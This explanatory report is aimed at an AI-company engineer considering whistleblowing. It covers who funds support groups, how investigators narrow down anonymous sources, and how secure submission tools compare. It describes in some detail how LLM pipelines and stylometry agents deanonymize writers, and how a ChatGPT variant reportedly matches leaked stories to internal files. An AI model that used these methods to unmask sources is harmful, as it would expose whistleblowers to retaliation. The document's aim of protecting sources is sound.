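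The experts may have ties to developers. AIWI excludes anyone employed by, or meaningfully involved with, an organization related to the insider's own. But it does not ask where the insider works, so it cannot check whether an expert has a grant from that company or depends on it for access to models. Outside evaluators can depend heavily on such access. Labenz says that when OpenAI removed him, it hinted that METR, an outside evaluator he was working with, might lose access if it worked with people OpenAI did not trust. Experts could also be biased in the opposite direction, as people who volunteer to advise worried insiders may be quicker than most to see a danger. Asking for named experts would let the engineer check their funding and past statements. It would also make sense to ask for at least one known sceptic of AI risk.

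Delay is the most serious problem for this engineer. The release is three weeks away, and answers from Third Opinion can take several weeks, although AIWI says it can try to go faster. The engineer should call a lawyer first, because waiting for an answer could use up all the time in which a report might still change the decision. AIWI also accepts questions from lawyers, so the lawyer could send the general question to Third Opinion while looking for an expert who can hear the rest. If neither answers in time, the lawyer can help the engineer decide whether the belief is already reasonable enough to report.

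## Who pays for support organizations and what that does to their independence

The engineer would probably pay nothing for a nonprofit's advice, because donors pay for it. Most of the money from publicly named donors comes from two technology investors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who both backed Anthropic in its first year. Private lawyers can work without donors when a client stands to win money, because they take a share. People who warn about a dangerous model seldom win any, so the engineer depends on the donors.

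### Named donors and amounts

The most useful public record is the grant list of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a website that collects applications from charities and recommends to a few wealthy donors which ones to fund. Jaan Tallinn, one of Skype's founding engineers, has supported it since 2019. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was a donor in the 2026 round.

| Organization | Year | Donor | Recommended grant | Extra if matched |
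|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASST | 2024 | Tallinn | $278,000 | None |
| LASST | 2025 | Tallinn | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| LASST | 2026 | Tallinn | $287,000 | $172,000 |
| LASST | 2026 | Moskovitz | $553,000 | None |
| AIWI | 2025 | Tallinn | $251,000 | None |
| Psst | 2026 | Tallinn | $38,000 | $51,000 |
| Psst | 2026 | Moskovitz | $205,000 | None |

These are recommendations, and some may never have become payments. A group receives the matched money only if it raises funds elsewhere. LASST, for example, had to raise $50,000 from other donors by 31 March 2026 to receive Tallinn's $50,000.

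LASST has other income. Lucido's *Legal Advocates for Safe Science and*, a summary of LASST's tax filing, puts its 2024 revenue at $756,000. Even if that includes all of that year's SFF grant, about $478,000 came from sources the summary does not identify. The full filing might not identify them either, because US charities can leave donors' names out of the public copy.

AIWI received its grant through its host, Whistleblower-Netzwerk. It is not on the 2026 list, though it may not have applied. AIWI calls itself independent on its About page but names no donor there. Three of the ten people listed on the page are volunteers.

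Psst's earlier money is harder to trace. Co-founder Rebecca Petras said it came from individual donors and a private tech foundation, which *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025) does not name. Psst also does not pay its legal fellows, who must bring funding from a university, law firm or other institution. A law firm could therefore be paying the person who reads an insider's first message. Psst asks applicants who funds them, but its page does not list the current fellow's funder.

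Private individuals and foundations support The Signals Network, according to its page *Our Donors and Financials*. The group thanks its organizational donors there and links to its tax filings, which show a steep fall in income. Its revenue was $2.16 million in the year to June 2023, according to Cause IQ, a nonprofit data service. By 2025 it was $730,000, against spending of $973,000, according to ProPublica's *The Signals Network Inc*. At that rate of loss, its assets of $601,000 would last about two and a half years. The group received no grant in SFF's main rounds from 2024 to 2026.

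### How SFF chooses

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's donors rely on assessors. The 2025 round had twelve, three of whom stayed anonymous, according to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Each assessor estimated how much good additional money would do at each applicant. Tallinn chose how much to defer to each assessor, software combined the numbers, and he could then adjust the final amounts. The system favours projects that at least one assessor is excited about, so a group can get a grant without broad support.

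One of the six assessors in the main track, which accounted for $197,000 of AIWI's $251,000, was Nathan Labenz, a podcast host who has donated to AIWI and helped it raise money. Recommending a charity one already supports is not improper, but the published figures are broken down only by track, so an outsider cannot tell whether Labenz scored AIWI's application or recused himself.

### When a fine pays the lawyer

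A contingency lawyer charges nothing up front and takes a share of what the client wins. The SEC's award programme makes this worthwhile in securities cases because it pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money collected when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million.

Suppose a developer misled its shareholders about a dangerous model and pays a penalty of $20 million. The award would be between $2 million and $6 million. A lawyer who had agreed on a third of it would earn between about $670,000 and $2 million. If the penalty were $900,000, both of them would get nothing. (AIWI writes that contingency lawyers receive 15–30% of what the government recovers, but this looks like the whistleblower's own share under the False Claims Act. The lawyer's fee normally comes out of that share.)

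Suppose the engineer's warning works, and the company repeats the test, finds that the danger is real and cancels the release. This is about as good a result as the public could get. But no investor has lost anything and there is no penalty, so there is no award and the lawyer isn't paid. A fine under another law would not necessarily change that, since neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act gives whistleblowers a share of the penalties.

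A whistleblower could fund a case through the False Claims Act if the developer had defrauded the government, for instance by selling the Pentagon a model with false claims about its safety tests. A company that loses must also pay the whistleblower's legal fees, which makes smaller cases worth taking. AIWI puts the average award at about $140,000 and estimates that whistleblowers earn 7–10% less a year afterwards. Someone earning $400,000 would lose the equivalent of that award in three and a half to five years, before accounting for tax and the lawyer's share.

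Contingency fees can also pay for retaliation claims. Jones reports that lawyers in Psst's network work either for free or on contingency, which means they are paid only if a worker sues and wins money, for example after being fired for raising concerns. Contingency suits senior staff who have lost large salaries. A contractor on modest pay may have too small a claim to attract a lawyer, and an engineer who still has a job has no lost pay to claim.

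### What the defence funds cover

A legal defence fund can pay for a case that will never earn money. LASST, Psst and The Signals Network have each offered such a fund to AI insiders, though it is unclear whether LASST's is still open.

According to AIWI, LASST's fund covers legal advice before and after a disclosure, court costs, responses to subpoenas and retaliation claims. It can also pay technical experts whose work relates to the legal services, such as the one the engineer's lawyer would need to hire. Whistleblowers don't have to show financial need, but relatives and journalists who apply do. LASST prefers to pay after the client has incurred the expense, but will pay in advance if necessary. The engineer may therefore need savings or a lawyer willing to wait for payment.

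The Signals Network can also pay for outside lawyers, while AIWI describes Psst's coverage of their fees as "limited". An insider can combine funds, with LASST paying the lawyer and another group paying the therapist.

Each fund can reject any case and decide how much to give. None supports disclosures of illegally obtained information. LASST also requires that the whistleblower's primary purpose be to protect the public interest. That could exclude someone who mainly wants an SEC award or has a grudge, even if the warning is correct, though a charity spending donors' money has more reason than a court to ask about motive.

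The larger problem is the amount of money. AIWI's pages on the funds do not give their sizes. LASST could pay for five retaliation cases at the top of AIWI's cost range if it spent everything SFF recommended for it in 2026, including the matched part, and Psst could pay for one. The Signals Network's total spending in 2025, including staff, was about $24,000 for each of the roughly 40 cases it reports in a year.

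### Public money

Little public money reaches AI staff in private companies. Canada's integrity commissioner can pay for some legal advice, but deals only with wrongdoing in the federal public sector. The Netherlands finances an authority that advises whistleblowers for free, and the EU directive lets other member states offer financial help. The US Labor Department investigates some retaliation complaints for free, but does not act as the worker's lawyer.

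Public funding would let a support group take cases that private donors find dull. It would also expose the group to the same political pressure that regulators face, and its grant would be easy to cut.

### Donors who have invested in AI developers

Anthropic announced in May 2021 that Tallinn had led its $124 million funding round and that Moskovitz had taken part. Moskovitz made most of his fortune from Facebook, now Meta, which also trains frontier models. SFF's grant lists do not cover donors' investments, including how much of Anthropic either man still owns.

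An Anthropic employee who goes to LASST may therefore be asking for help against a company that LASST's donors partly own. If an OpenAI employee goes to LASST, a damaging report could benefit Anthropic, and OpenAI could say that a rival's investors had paid for it. The second problem seems more likely in practice, because a donor will rarely hear about a confidential case in time to interfere, while a company's lawyers can look up SFF's list in minutes.

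American professional rules give clients some protection from the influence of donors. Lawyers may not let whoever pays them direct their professional judgement, and they may not share a client's secrets with a donor without the client's consent. These rules apply to the lawyers at LASST and Psst, but not to AIWI, which does not represent anyone. They also do not stop a donor from declining to renew a grant after a case the donor disliked.

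There is no public evidence that Tallinn or Moskovitz has tried to influence a case. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists speed limits on AI, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches among Tallinn's stated priorities as a donor, and these measures would hurt him as an investor.

### Donors with one view of AI risk

Those priorities could also affect which cases a group wants to take. Most of SFF's grants go to reducing existential risk from AI, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classifies 86% of the 2025 money as AI funding. Suppose an insider has evidence that a company exaggerates how dangerous its models are, perhaps to win government contracts. A group that relies on donors who fear those dangers might be less eager to help. Psst has worked on issues other than catastrophic risk. It helped expose Microsoft's contracts with the oil industry, though that was before the SFF grants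 of 2026.

People who share a donor can also be less independent of one another than they look. In 2026 SFF recommended $775,000 from Tallinn for METR, the outside evaluator, plus up to $1.4 million in matching money. It also recommended $807,000 from him for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. An engineer could get help from a lawyer at LASST, an expert at METR and a reporter supported by Tarbell, all partly funded by Tallinn. The three might well agree because the evidence is good, but a sceptical reader would be right to give their agreement less weight than that of people with no common funder.

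### Lawyers and groups that need results

A contingency lawyer has a financial reason to prefer the SEC to a recipient that cannot pay an award. The engineer wants someone to look at the model within three weeks, but an award case can take years and pays only if the sanctions are large. The lawyer might honestly believe that the SEC is the best recipient and still write too much about what investors were told and too little about what the model can do. Asking what the lawyer would earn from a report to each possible recipient is a sensible precaution.

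Referrals can raise the same problem. Mary Inman, a Psst board member, is a partner in a firm that handles award cases. That experience is useful on a board, but Psst's About page has no policy on whether Psst may refer clients to her firm, or on what terms.

Nonprofits have their own reasons to prefer some cases. Berkman Klein Center's *Impact Litigation for Safe AI* describes LASST as the first impact-litigation nonprofit devoted to safe AI. Impact litigation aims to change the law or an industry's behaviour as well as help the client. A confidential settlement might suit an engineer but set no precedent. The engineer decides whether to accept it, but the nonprofit decides whom to represent, and it may be less willing to take on someone who wants a quiet outcome.

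Support organizations also have a reason to seek publicity, because they can show donors a famous client but not a confidential success. Scarce funding makes this worse. In *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, Scorah and Petras (2026), who both helped found Psst, write that organizations holding AI companies to account compete for "the same small pot of funds". They want funders to pool their money in joint projects, which would reduce the rivalry but might also leave an insider with fewer places to turn if a joint project rejected the case.

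### What an outsider can check

The Signals Network reserves the right to refuse or return any donation that might undermine its credibility, independence or reputation. Outsiders can't test whether it follows this policy unless they know which donations it has turned down. Its tax filings are easier to check, but they show how much money it received, not what the donors wanted.

AIWI says it is independent, but its About page has no policy on donors. Its conflict-of-interest rules for Third Opinion apply to the experts who answer questions. Psst calls itself non-partisan, but its About page has no donor policy either. According to AIWI's guide, LASST decides on grants case by case. The guide mentions no safeguard against pressure from donors. Confidentiality makes these groups' independence harder to judge, because a group that turned down an insider to please a donor probably would not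 publish the case.

Other AI nonprofits are more open about their funding. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the donor, month and amount for every donation of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Anyone can compare these entries with the funder's own records. The AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's effects on society, refuses all corporate donations. That rule would do little for a support group for AI insiders, because Tallinn and Moskovitz give as individuals. Such a group would need to name its large donors and disclose whether each holds shares in a frontier developer.

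Before signing an engagement letter, the engineer can ask who provides more than a tenth of the group's income, whether any of those funders owns part of the engineer's employer, and who outside the legal team can see the list of cases. A lawyer can answer these questions without revealing anything about another client. An Anthropic employee who dislikes the answers could try The Signals Network, which received no SFF grant in those rounds, though the same questions apply there.

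## How an anonymous source can be identified

A recipient can promise never to reveal a source's name, but the company may still work it out. This is called deanonymization, and it is mostly done by elimination. An investigator lists everyone who could have written the report and crosses off anyone the evidence rules out.

The company may never see the report, but a regulator has to ask questions to investigate, and the company can infer from them what the regulator has heard. If the AI Office asks why a release summary left out a biological-risk result, the company can assume that someone who knew about both the result and the summary has talked.

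### Counting suspects in bits

The people left on the investigator's list form the anonymity set, and information theory measures the size of this set in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that rules out half of the suspects, so singling out one of N equally likely suspects takes log₂ N bits. That is three bits for eight suspects and about twelve for the 4,000 staff at the engineer's company.

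| What the company knows about the source | Suspects | Bits still needed | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works at the company | 4,000 | 12.0 | – |
| Could open the test report | 40 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Opened it that week | 12 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Had objected in writing | 3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

By describing the test result, the engineer gives away more than half of the twelve bits needed to identify them. No channel can prevent this, even an encrypted intake system that leaves no trace on any device or network, because the report must come from someone who knew the result, and the company already has a list of the forty people who could open the file.

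Details that point to no one on their own can also narrow the set of possible sources when combined. To notice the omission, the author must have read both the summary and the test report. If only five of the report's twelve readers also received the summary, the set shrinks to five people, which leaves 2.3 bits of uncertainty.

The step from twelve suspects to three is less reliable because it rests on a guess about motive. If the engineer never objected, the company will be investigating three innocent colleagues. If an investigator thought each objector was five times as likely to be the source as each of the other nine readers, they would give each objector a 21% chance and each other reader 4%. An engineer who had stayed quiet would then draw less suspicion, and the objectors would draw more.

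### Access logs and marked copies

Logs can identify a source quickly. In 2017 the US National Security Agency learned that a news site had one of its classified reports. According to the FBI's affidavit, an audit found that six people had printed the report, and that one of them, Reality Winner, had emailed the site from her work computer.

Wide access protects a source only if nobody records who opens what. *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report published by NDTV in November 2026, says that anyone who could access OpenAI's code could also see technical details of many projects they did not work on. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories and has restricted access to it. The company has good reason to do this, since spies want the same files. But cutting the number of people with access from 400 to 40,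 for example, would also remove 3.3 bits of anonymity from any insider who later reports what is in them.

In GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, Jennifer Gibson of Psst says that companies across the tech industry responded to Frances Haugen's disclosures by locking down information and watching staff more closely. She says the people who come to Psst now have fewer major pieces of information.

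A company can also mark documents by giving each reader a slightly different copy. Elon Musk wrote on Twitter in 2022 that Tesla had once caught a leaker by sending apparently identical emails with either one or two spaces between sentences. Each gap carries one bit, so twelve gaps can produce 4,096 distinct copies, enough for everyone at the engineer's company. Retyping the text removes the spacing pattern but preserves any differences in wording. If the company varied a minor figure instead, even a careful paraphrase could show which copy was leaked.

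Printed pages can also be traced, because many colour laser printers add faint yellow dots that encode the printer's serial number and the time. Researchers found such dots in the published scan of the document Winner printed, although the FBI's affidavit relied on the logs. There appears to be no public evidence that AI developers mark their test reports, but the engineer could not tell from a single copy whether it was marked, so it is safer to send none.

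### Phones, laptops and accounts

OpenAI's search for a leaker in September 2026 extended to personal phones. The Information had reported on 1 September that the company's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation, and its security staff asked three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their phones. OpenAI later dismissed all three. This account comes from *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Hindustan Times.

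The investigators found that some of the three researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. He and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages as a reason for dismissing them. OpenAI replied that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the inquiry had found a breach beyond what the researchers described, but did not specify it. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

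The public record does not settle who the article's source was, but it shows that deleting messages can leave metadata behind, in this case a contact's name and the fact that somebody had turned on a timer. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, which is fair, but the company could still treat them as suspicious. Removing secrets from shared documents was no protection either. The researchers' letter, as quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), says that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

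A criminal case from the same autumn suggests how many other records an investigation can use. Prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer hid a recording device in an executive conference room. The charge is unproven, and the case did not involve an attempt to report a danger. According to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly planting $14 recording device*, the evidence includes his searches in a workplace tool, prompts on a chatbot account in his spouse's name, and the contents of a bag he had left unattended. Using a relative's account may therefore do very little to hide an insider's identity.

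The standard advice is to avoid using any work equipment. GIJN tested Psst's digital safe and found that it repeatedly reminds people never to use a work device. Avoiding work devices removes the easiest evidence, but only if the source hasn't already searched for whistleblower lawyers on the company laptop.

### Timing and earlier objections

The figure of twelve suspects already depends on timing. If the company learns that the report reached the regulator on a Friday, it can rule out everyone who first opened the file after that. A regulator can make this evidence less precise by not revealing when it received the report and by waiting before it contacts the company.

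Earlier complaints are harder to disguise because they were made under the source's own name. Balesni, Korbak and Wang had all posted regularly about AI safety in the weeks before their dismissal, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. They say they had also raised concerns inside OpenAI about model designs that would be harder to monitor. OpenAI says it did not dismiss them for this. Both accounts are consistent with the facts, since people who worry about a design are likely both to object to it and to discuss it with outside experts. They would turn up in a leak inquiry even if nobody had set out to target them.

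The engineer may still have good reason to object in writing. Doing so puts their name on the list of suspects, but it may also get the problem fixed without any outside report. If the company retaliates, the written objection can help show that the company knew about the concern.

OpenAI has investigated leaks before. In early 2024 it advertised for an "insider risk investigator", according to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*, and that April it dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that Aschenbrenner disputed the allegation and said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

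### A ChatGPT that looks for leakers

AI may speed up the first stage of such an investigation. In February 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarized a report in The Information about how OpenAI's security team investigates news stories. The team gives the text of a story to a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The system then suggests files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them.

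The report relies on one unnamed person, and this tool is not known to have identified a source. OpenAI said in October that its models had helped it find out who planted the recording device, but *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the newspaper got no reply when it asked for more information. Tracing a device is also a different task from matching a text to internal files.

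The method is still plausible because it automates the largest reduction in the table, from 4,000 suspects to forty. A human investigator could do this too, but might need days to find every document that mentions the result. But the tool can find only what people wrote down. If the engineer had heard about the result over lunch, the tool would list forty people who could open the file, and the engineer might not be among them.

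### Linking people by what they write about

Researchers have tested whether language models can identify people from ordinary writing, with no access to company files. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built three datasets in which they already knew the right answers:

- 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had publicly linked them to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. The team removed the links and other direct identifiers, then searched for the matching accounts among about 89,000.
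- 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films both in the site's main film forum and in smaller ones. The task was to match each person's posts across the two.
- 5,000 Reddit users whose comments the team split into an earlier and a later part, with a year removed in between. The task was to find the later part among 10,000 candidates.

The pipeline has four stages. A language model first extracts identifying details from the posts, such as a profession, a city or an unusual hobby. The system turns these details into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for similar texts, and uses them to find the nearest candidates. A model then reasons about the shortlist and picks the best match, if there is one. Finally, the system ranks its matches by confidence and leaves out the doubtful ones.

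Precision is the share of the system's guesses that are right, and recall is the share of the people it could have found that it did find. At 99% precision, the pipeline linked 45.1% of the LinkedIn profiles to the right account, while an older method, adapted from a well-known attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, linked 0.1%. At the same precision, the pipeline found about a third of the users split by date but only 2.8% of the film fans, and the older method found almost nobody in either group. When the team required only 90% precision, the pipeline's recall for LinkedIn profiles rose to about 55%.

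People who had shared more detail were much easier to identify. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

Another of the team's experiments is closer to the engineer's case. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. Lermen and colleagues gave an AI agent profiles of 33 of these scientists who had talked about their past research. The agent searched the web and correctly identified nine, as far as the team could tell from checking by hand. It named the wrong person twice. A single conversation about someone's work was sometimes enough to identify them, because the public record described the same work.

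### Writing style

Lermen and colleagues mostly used what people said, but stylometry identifies authors by how they write, for example by their sentence length and comma frequency. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested this on news articles with known authors. Their agent extracts basic facts from an article, searches for possible authors, compares the article's style with samples of their work, and explains which features identified the author. To compare styles, it calculates measures such as average sentence length and number of distinct words, then gives them to the language model GPT-4.1 along with the texts.

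In the easier test, the agent had to pick out articles by known suspects from a set in which half the articles were by unrelated authors. Zhang and Zhang scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. With one suspect and 500 samples of that person's writing, the agent scored 0.827. A simple comparison of embeddings scored 0.500, and a language model without the style measurements scored 0.681. But the agent's score fell to 0.595 with three suspects and 0.363 with ten.

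The harder test gave the agent no suspects. Without a database of authors, it never found the right one. With a database, it ranked the right author first in 7.8% of cases and among its top three in 15.6%.

Zhang and Zhang also tested rewriting as a defence. They asked a language model either to paraphrase the article or to follow specific instructions drawn from the agent's explanation, such as to vary the sentence length or replace a favourite phrase.

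| Defence | F1 with one suspect | Author in top three, no suspects given |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.827 | 15.6% |
| Plain paraphrase | 0.762 | 3.5% |
| Guided rewriting | 0.561 | 1.2% |

Guided rewriting reduced the agent's accuracy to near chance, while plain paraphrasing hardly helped once there was a suspect. An insider's case is more likely to involve a suspect, so the weak result for paraphrasing matters more than the strong result without one. The guided result may overstate the protection, because the same agent supplied the rewriting instructions and then tried to recognize the rewritten articles. A different system might notice features that this agent ignored.

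### What applies to a short report from a small team

Neither paper tested a short confidential report by one of a dozen colleagues. In some ways, the engineer would be easier to identify than the writers in the experiments. There are far fewer suspects, and in the LinkedIn test, cutting the number of candidates from 89,000 to ten raised recall at 90% precision from 55% to 90%. The company also knows that the author is almost certainly on its staff list, and it has years of messages from each of the twelve. Zhang and Zhang's agent stopped improving at around 300 samples per author, and an employer could easily have that many.

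Other conditions are much better for the source. The Reddit users split by date had written at least 100 comments on each side of the gap, and they often mentioned cities, jobs and hobbies. A two-page report about one test has none of that, so the pipeline of Lermen and colleagues would have little to extract. Writing style is also a poor guide, since Zhang and Zhang's agent did badly with ten suspects even when it had 500 articles by each. That agent compared news articles with other news articles, and the company would probably find it harder to compare a formal report with Slack messages.

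Even so, weak evidence is more useful in a small group. Suppose a style comparison makes one person four times as likely to be the author as anyone else (two bits of information). Among 4,000 staff, the probability that they are the author would rise from 0.025% to 0.1%, which is still too low to be useful. Among twelve, it would rise from 8% to 27%. The company would still probably have the wrong person, but it could interview all twelve in a single day and might start with that one.

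The facts in the report put the engineer at greater risk than its style does. Rewriting is meant to keep those facts, and a company can match them against its own files.

### What lowers the risk, and what it costs

Leaving out detail protects the engineer most. If the engineer reports that the company omits dangerous results from its release summaries but doesn't specify which ones, the source might be any of 300 employees instead of twelve, which removes 4.6 bits of identifying information. But the recipient could hardly tell such a report from office gossip, and would need the kind of detail the engineer left out to check it. A vague report may also fail to show the specific danger that SB 53 requires for protection.

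Waiting would add little to the engineer's anonymity. If 25 people have opened the file by the time the engineer reports, the gain is about one bit, meaning the number of possible sources has roughly doubled. Meanwhile the release gets closer, and a recipient may reasonably ask why someone who feared a biological weapon waited. Delay makes more sense when the concern is an ongoing practice rather than a single release.

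Paraphrasing the document protects against marks in its wording and layout, and guided rewriting can also disguise the engineer's style. Any AI model the engineer uses should run on their own computer. But a paraphrase is weak evidence, because the recipient cannot check its formatting or wording against other company documents. The model may also make an unnoticed change to a technical term that an expert would have recognized.

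If the engineer reports through a lawyer, the report is in the lawyer's writing style, but the facts in it still point to the same twelve readers. The recipient also has someone to question, and a lawyer with a good reputation can add credibility by confirming that the client exists and was in a position to know. But the recipient has to trust the lawyer's judgement of a witness it cannot meet, and each answer takes longer.

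The engineer can avoid some of these drawbacks by telling the lawyer everything and letting the lawyer reveal it in stages. The first letter to the AI Office could suggest that it ask the company for all its biological-risk tests of the new model and every summary prepared for the release decision. The files the Office receives would then include the missing result, and the request would be broad enough to look like routine supervision to the company. This works only with a recipient that can demand documents. California's Attorney General might be unable to demand them if no law has been broken, and would probably need the details that point to the engineer.

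## What secure submission tools hide and what they do not

A submission tool may hide the content of a message, the identity of its author, or the fact that any contact took place. Few tools hide the contact, though most hide the content well. This is a serious gap for insiders, because an employer that knows an engineer wrote to a regulator can identify the engineer as the likely source of a report without reading it, even if the report itself reveals little.

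In December 2013, a Harvard student emailed bomb threats to the university through the anonymity network Tor. The emails did not reveal their author, but he had used Harvard's Wi-Fi, and its records showed that he had connected to Tor shortly before the threats arrived. He confessed when the FBI questioned him. An engineer who used Tor on the office network just before a report reached a regulator could come under suspicion in the same way.

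### Who might be looking

The employer is the most dangerous observer if the engineer uses a work laptop. Monitoring software can record the screen and keystrokes before anything is encrypted, so no submission tool protects against it. The employer may also ask to examine a personal phone, as OpenAI did in its leak inquiry.

An internet provider, or whoever runs the Wi-Fi, can usually tell which services a device connects to and when, but cannot read encrypted messages. The tool's operator could read anything its server handles unencrypted and can record visitors' IP addresses, the numbers that identify their internet connections.

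A court can order any of these parties to hand over records. A talk on protecting journalists' sources, *Designing the next generation of SecureDrop* (2025), lists subpoenas for a reporter's testimony, searches, and orders to phone companies and email providers. Collecting very little is the best protection against an order, because a court cannot obtain records that nobody kept.

Suppose the engineer is at home, on their own device, and wants to send one line: "Ask for every biological-risk test of the new model and every summary prepared for its release."

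### SecureDrop and GlobaLeaks

SecureDrop is free software that newsrooms and some nonprofits run on their own servers. The engineer opens the organization's page in Tor Browser and receives a random codename, which they use to log in instead of an email address. They type the message, and the server encrypts it. A journalist downloads the encrypted file and carries it on a USB stick to a laptop that never connects to the internet and holds the only key that can open the file. The engineer can return with the codename to read a reply.

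The internet provider learns that the engineer used Tor, but not for what. According to SecureDrop's *Threat Model*, the server handles the codename and the message in readable form as they arrive, and readable text may stay in its memory for up to 24 hours. An attacker who took over the server could read the message but would not learn the engineer's IP address from the connection, because Tor hides it. Someone who seized the engineer's computer could find traces of Tor Browser, though normally not of the sites visited. If they also found the codename written down, they could log in as the engineer and read any replies still there. This threat model describes an old version, 0.3, and newer installations can replace the isolated laptop with a workstation that opens files in separate virtual machines.

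GlobaLeaks is also free software, but it suits a wider range of organizations. Italy's anti-corruption authority used it to launch its national reporting platform in 2018. The engineer fills in a questionnaire, and the software encrypts the answers. The recipient gets an email notification, logs in and reads the report.

How well GlobaLeaks hides an engineer's identity depends on the browser. Its *Threat model* calls a report anonymous only if it comes through Tor Browser. With an ordinary browser, third parties might log the visitor's IP address, and someone watching the connection can tell whistleblowers from recipients by their traffic patterns. Anyone who can issue false security certificates could also read the report. Many companies can do this on their own laptops because they install a company certificate to inspect encrypted traffic.

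GlobaLeaks' administrators have no direct access to reports. But GlobaLeaks' *Application security* explains that the server briefly decrypts a user's keys while handling each request. A dishonest operator who altered the software could therefore probably capture the keys. An optional recovery feature also lets holders of special keys into other users' accounts, according to GlobaLeaks' *Encryption Protocol*. By default the platform deletes reports after 90 days, which limits what a court could later obtain from it but doesn't remove copies that recipients have already downloaded.

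### The kind of portal the EU uses

The AI Office does not appear to run its own software for its whistleblower tool. The address that Latvijas Banka gives for the tool belongs to Integrity Line, a product of the German company EQS Group. The European Central Bank (ECB) uses EQS for reports about banks, and its *Whistleblowing* page describes the process. The whistleblower fills in a form, uploads any documents, receives a report number for an inbox, and chooses a password. Nobody can restore access if the whistleblower forgets the number or the password. The ECB later moves the information to its own system where relevant and deletes it from the portal.

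If the AI Office works in a similar way, the engineer's message passes through EQS's servers to the Office's staff, who can read it. EQS Group's *The EQS Integrity Line whistleblowing hotline* claims that the company itself can never access report data, and the University of Luxembourg's *Whistleblowing privacy notice* (2023) tells the university's whistleblowers the same. EQS Group's *Give your people a safe way to speak up* adds that the company does not log IP addresses or identify devices.

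Outsiders cannot easily check these claims. EQS advertises AI that translates reports and scores their severity, so the software must have access to a readable copy of the report somewhere. Neither of EQS's pages specifies where, and it is unclear whether the AI Office uses these features. EQS also keeps daily backups for several years, so deleting a report from the portal may leave an encrypted copy behind.

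The most avoidable weakness is the EU tool's web address, which contains the words "AI Act" and "whistleblower". A browser encrypts the pages it loads but normally reveals the site's name to the network. An engineer who opened the tool on the company's Wi-Fi could therefore leave a record of contact with the AI Office, even though nobody on the network could read the report. Tor Browser would hide the name if the portal accepts connections from Tor.

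### Signal

Signal encrypts each message on the sender's phone. Signal's server passes the message along, but only the recipient's device can decrypt it. Opening an account requires a phone number, though users can hide the number from their contacts by using a username. When a US grand jury demanded a user's records in 2016, Signal could supply only the date the account was created and the date it last connected.

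The phones hold much more. Someone who unlocks the engineer's phone may find the recipient's name, any messages that have not yet disappeared, and the timer that deletes them. A court could also order the recipient to hand over what is on their own phone.

Sources still turn to Signal because it is convenient. *CoverDrop White Paper* (Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with five editors and reporters at The Guardian, who clearly preferred Signal to other digital tools. Journalists often ask sources who arrive through SecureDrop to move to Signal. A source who agrees gets faster replies, but replaces a codename with an account tied to a phone number.

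### CoverDrop

The Guardian's Secure Messaging feature, which opened to the public on 9 June 2025 (Gardner, 2025), hides the fact that a source is contacting the newspaper. It uses CoverDrop, a system that makes every copy of the newspaper's app send encrypted messages of the same size, almost all of them dummies. The designers particularly wanted to protect a source's first contact. *CoverDrop* (2022), the paper that introduced the system, found from workshops with news organizations that sources had no secure way to make that contact and moved to safer tools only later.

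Hugenroth and colleagues describe the path of a real message:

1. The app compresses the text and pads it to 512 bytes, which usually leaves room for more than 800 characters.
2. It encrypts the text for the journalist, then encrypts the result again for the CoverNode, a server on the newspaper's premises.
3. The message replaces a dummy in a queue of eight. After the engineer leaves the app, it waits for a random time, typically ten minutes on average, and sends the two messages at the front. Every other copy of the app does the same.
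4. The CoverNode removes the outer encryption, discards the dummies, shuffles the real messages and publishes them in a batch of fixed size, filled up with new dummies.
5. Each participating journalist's app downloads the whole batch and tries to open everything in it. Only the intended journalist's app can open the engineer's message.

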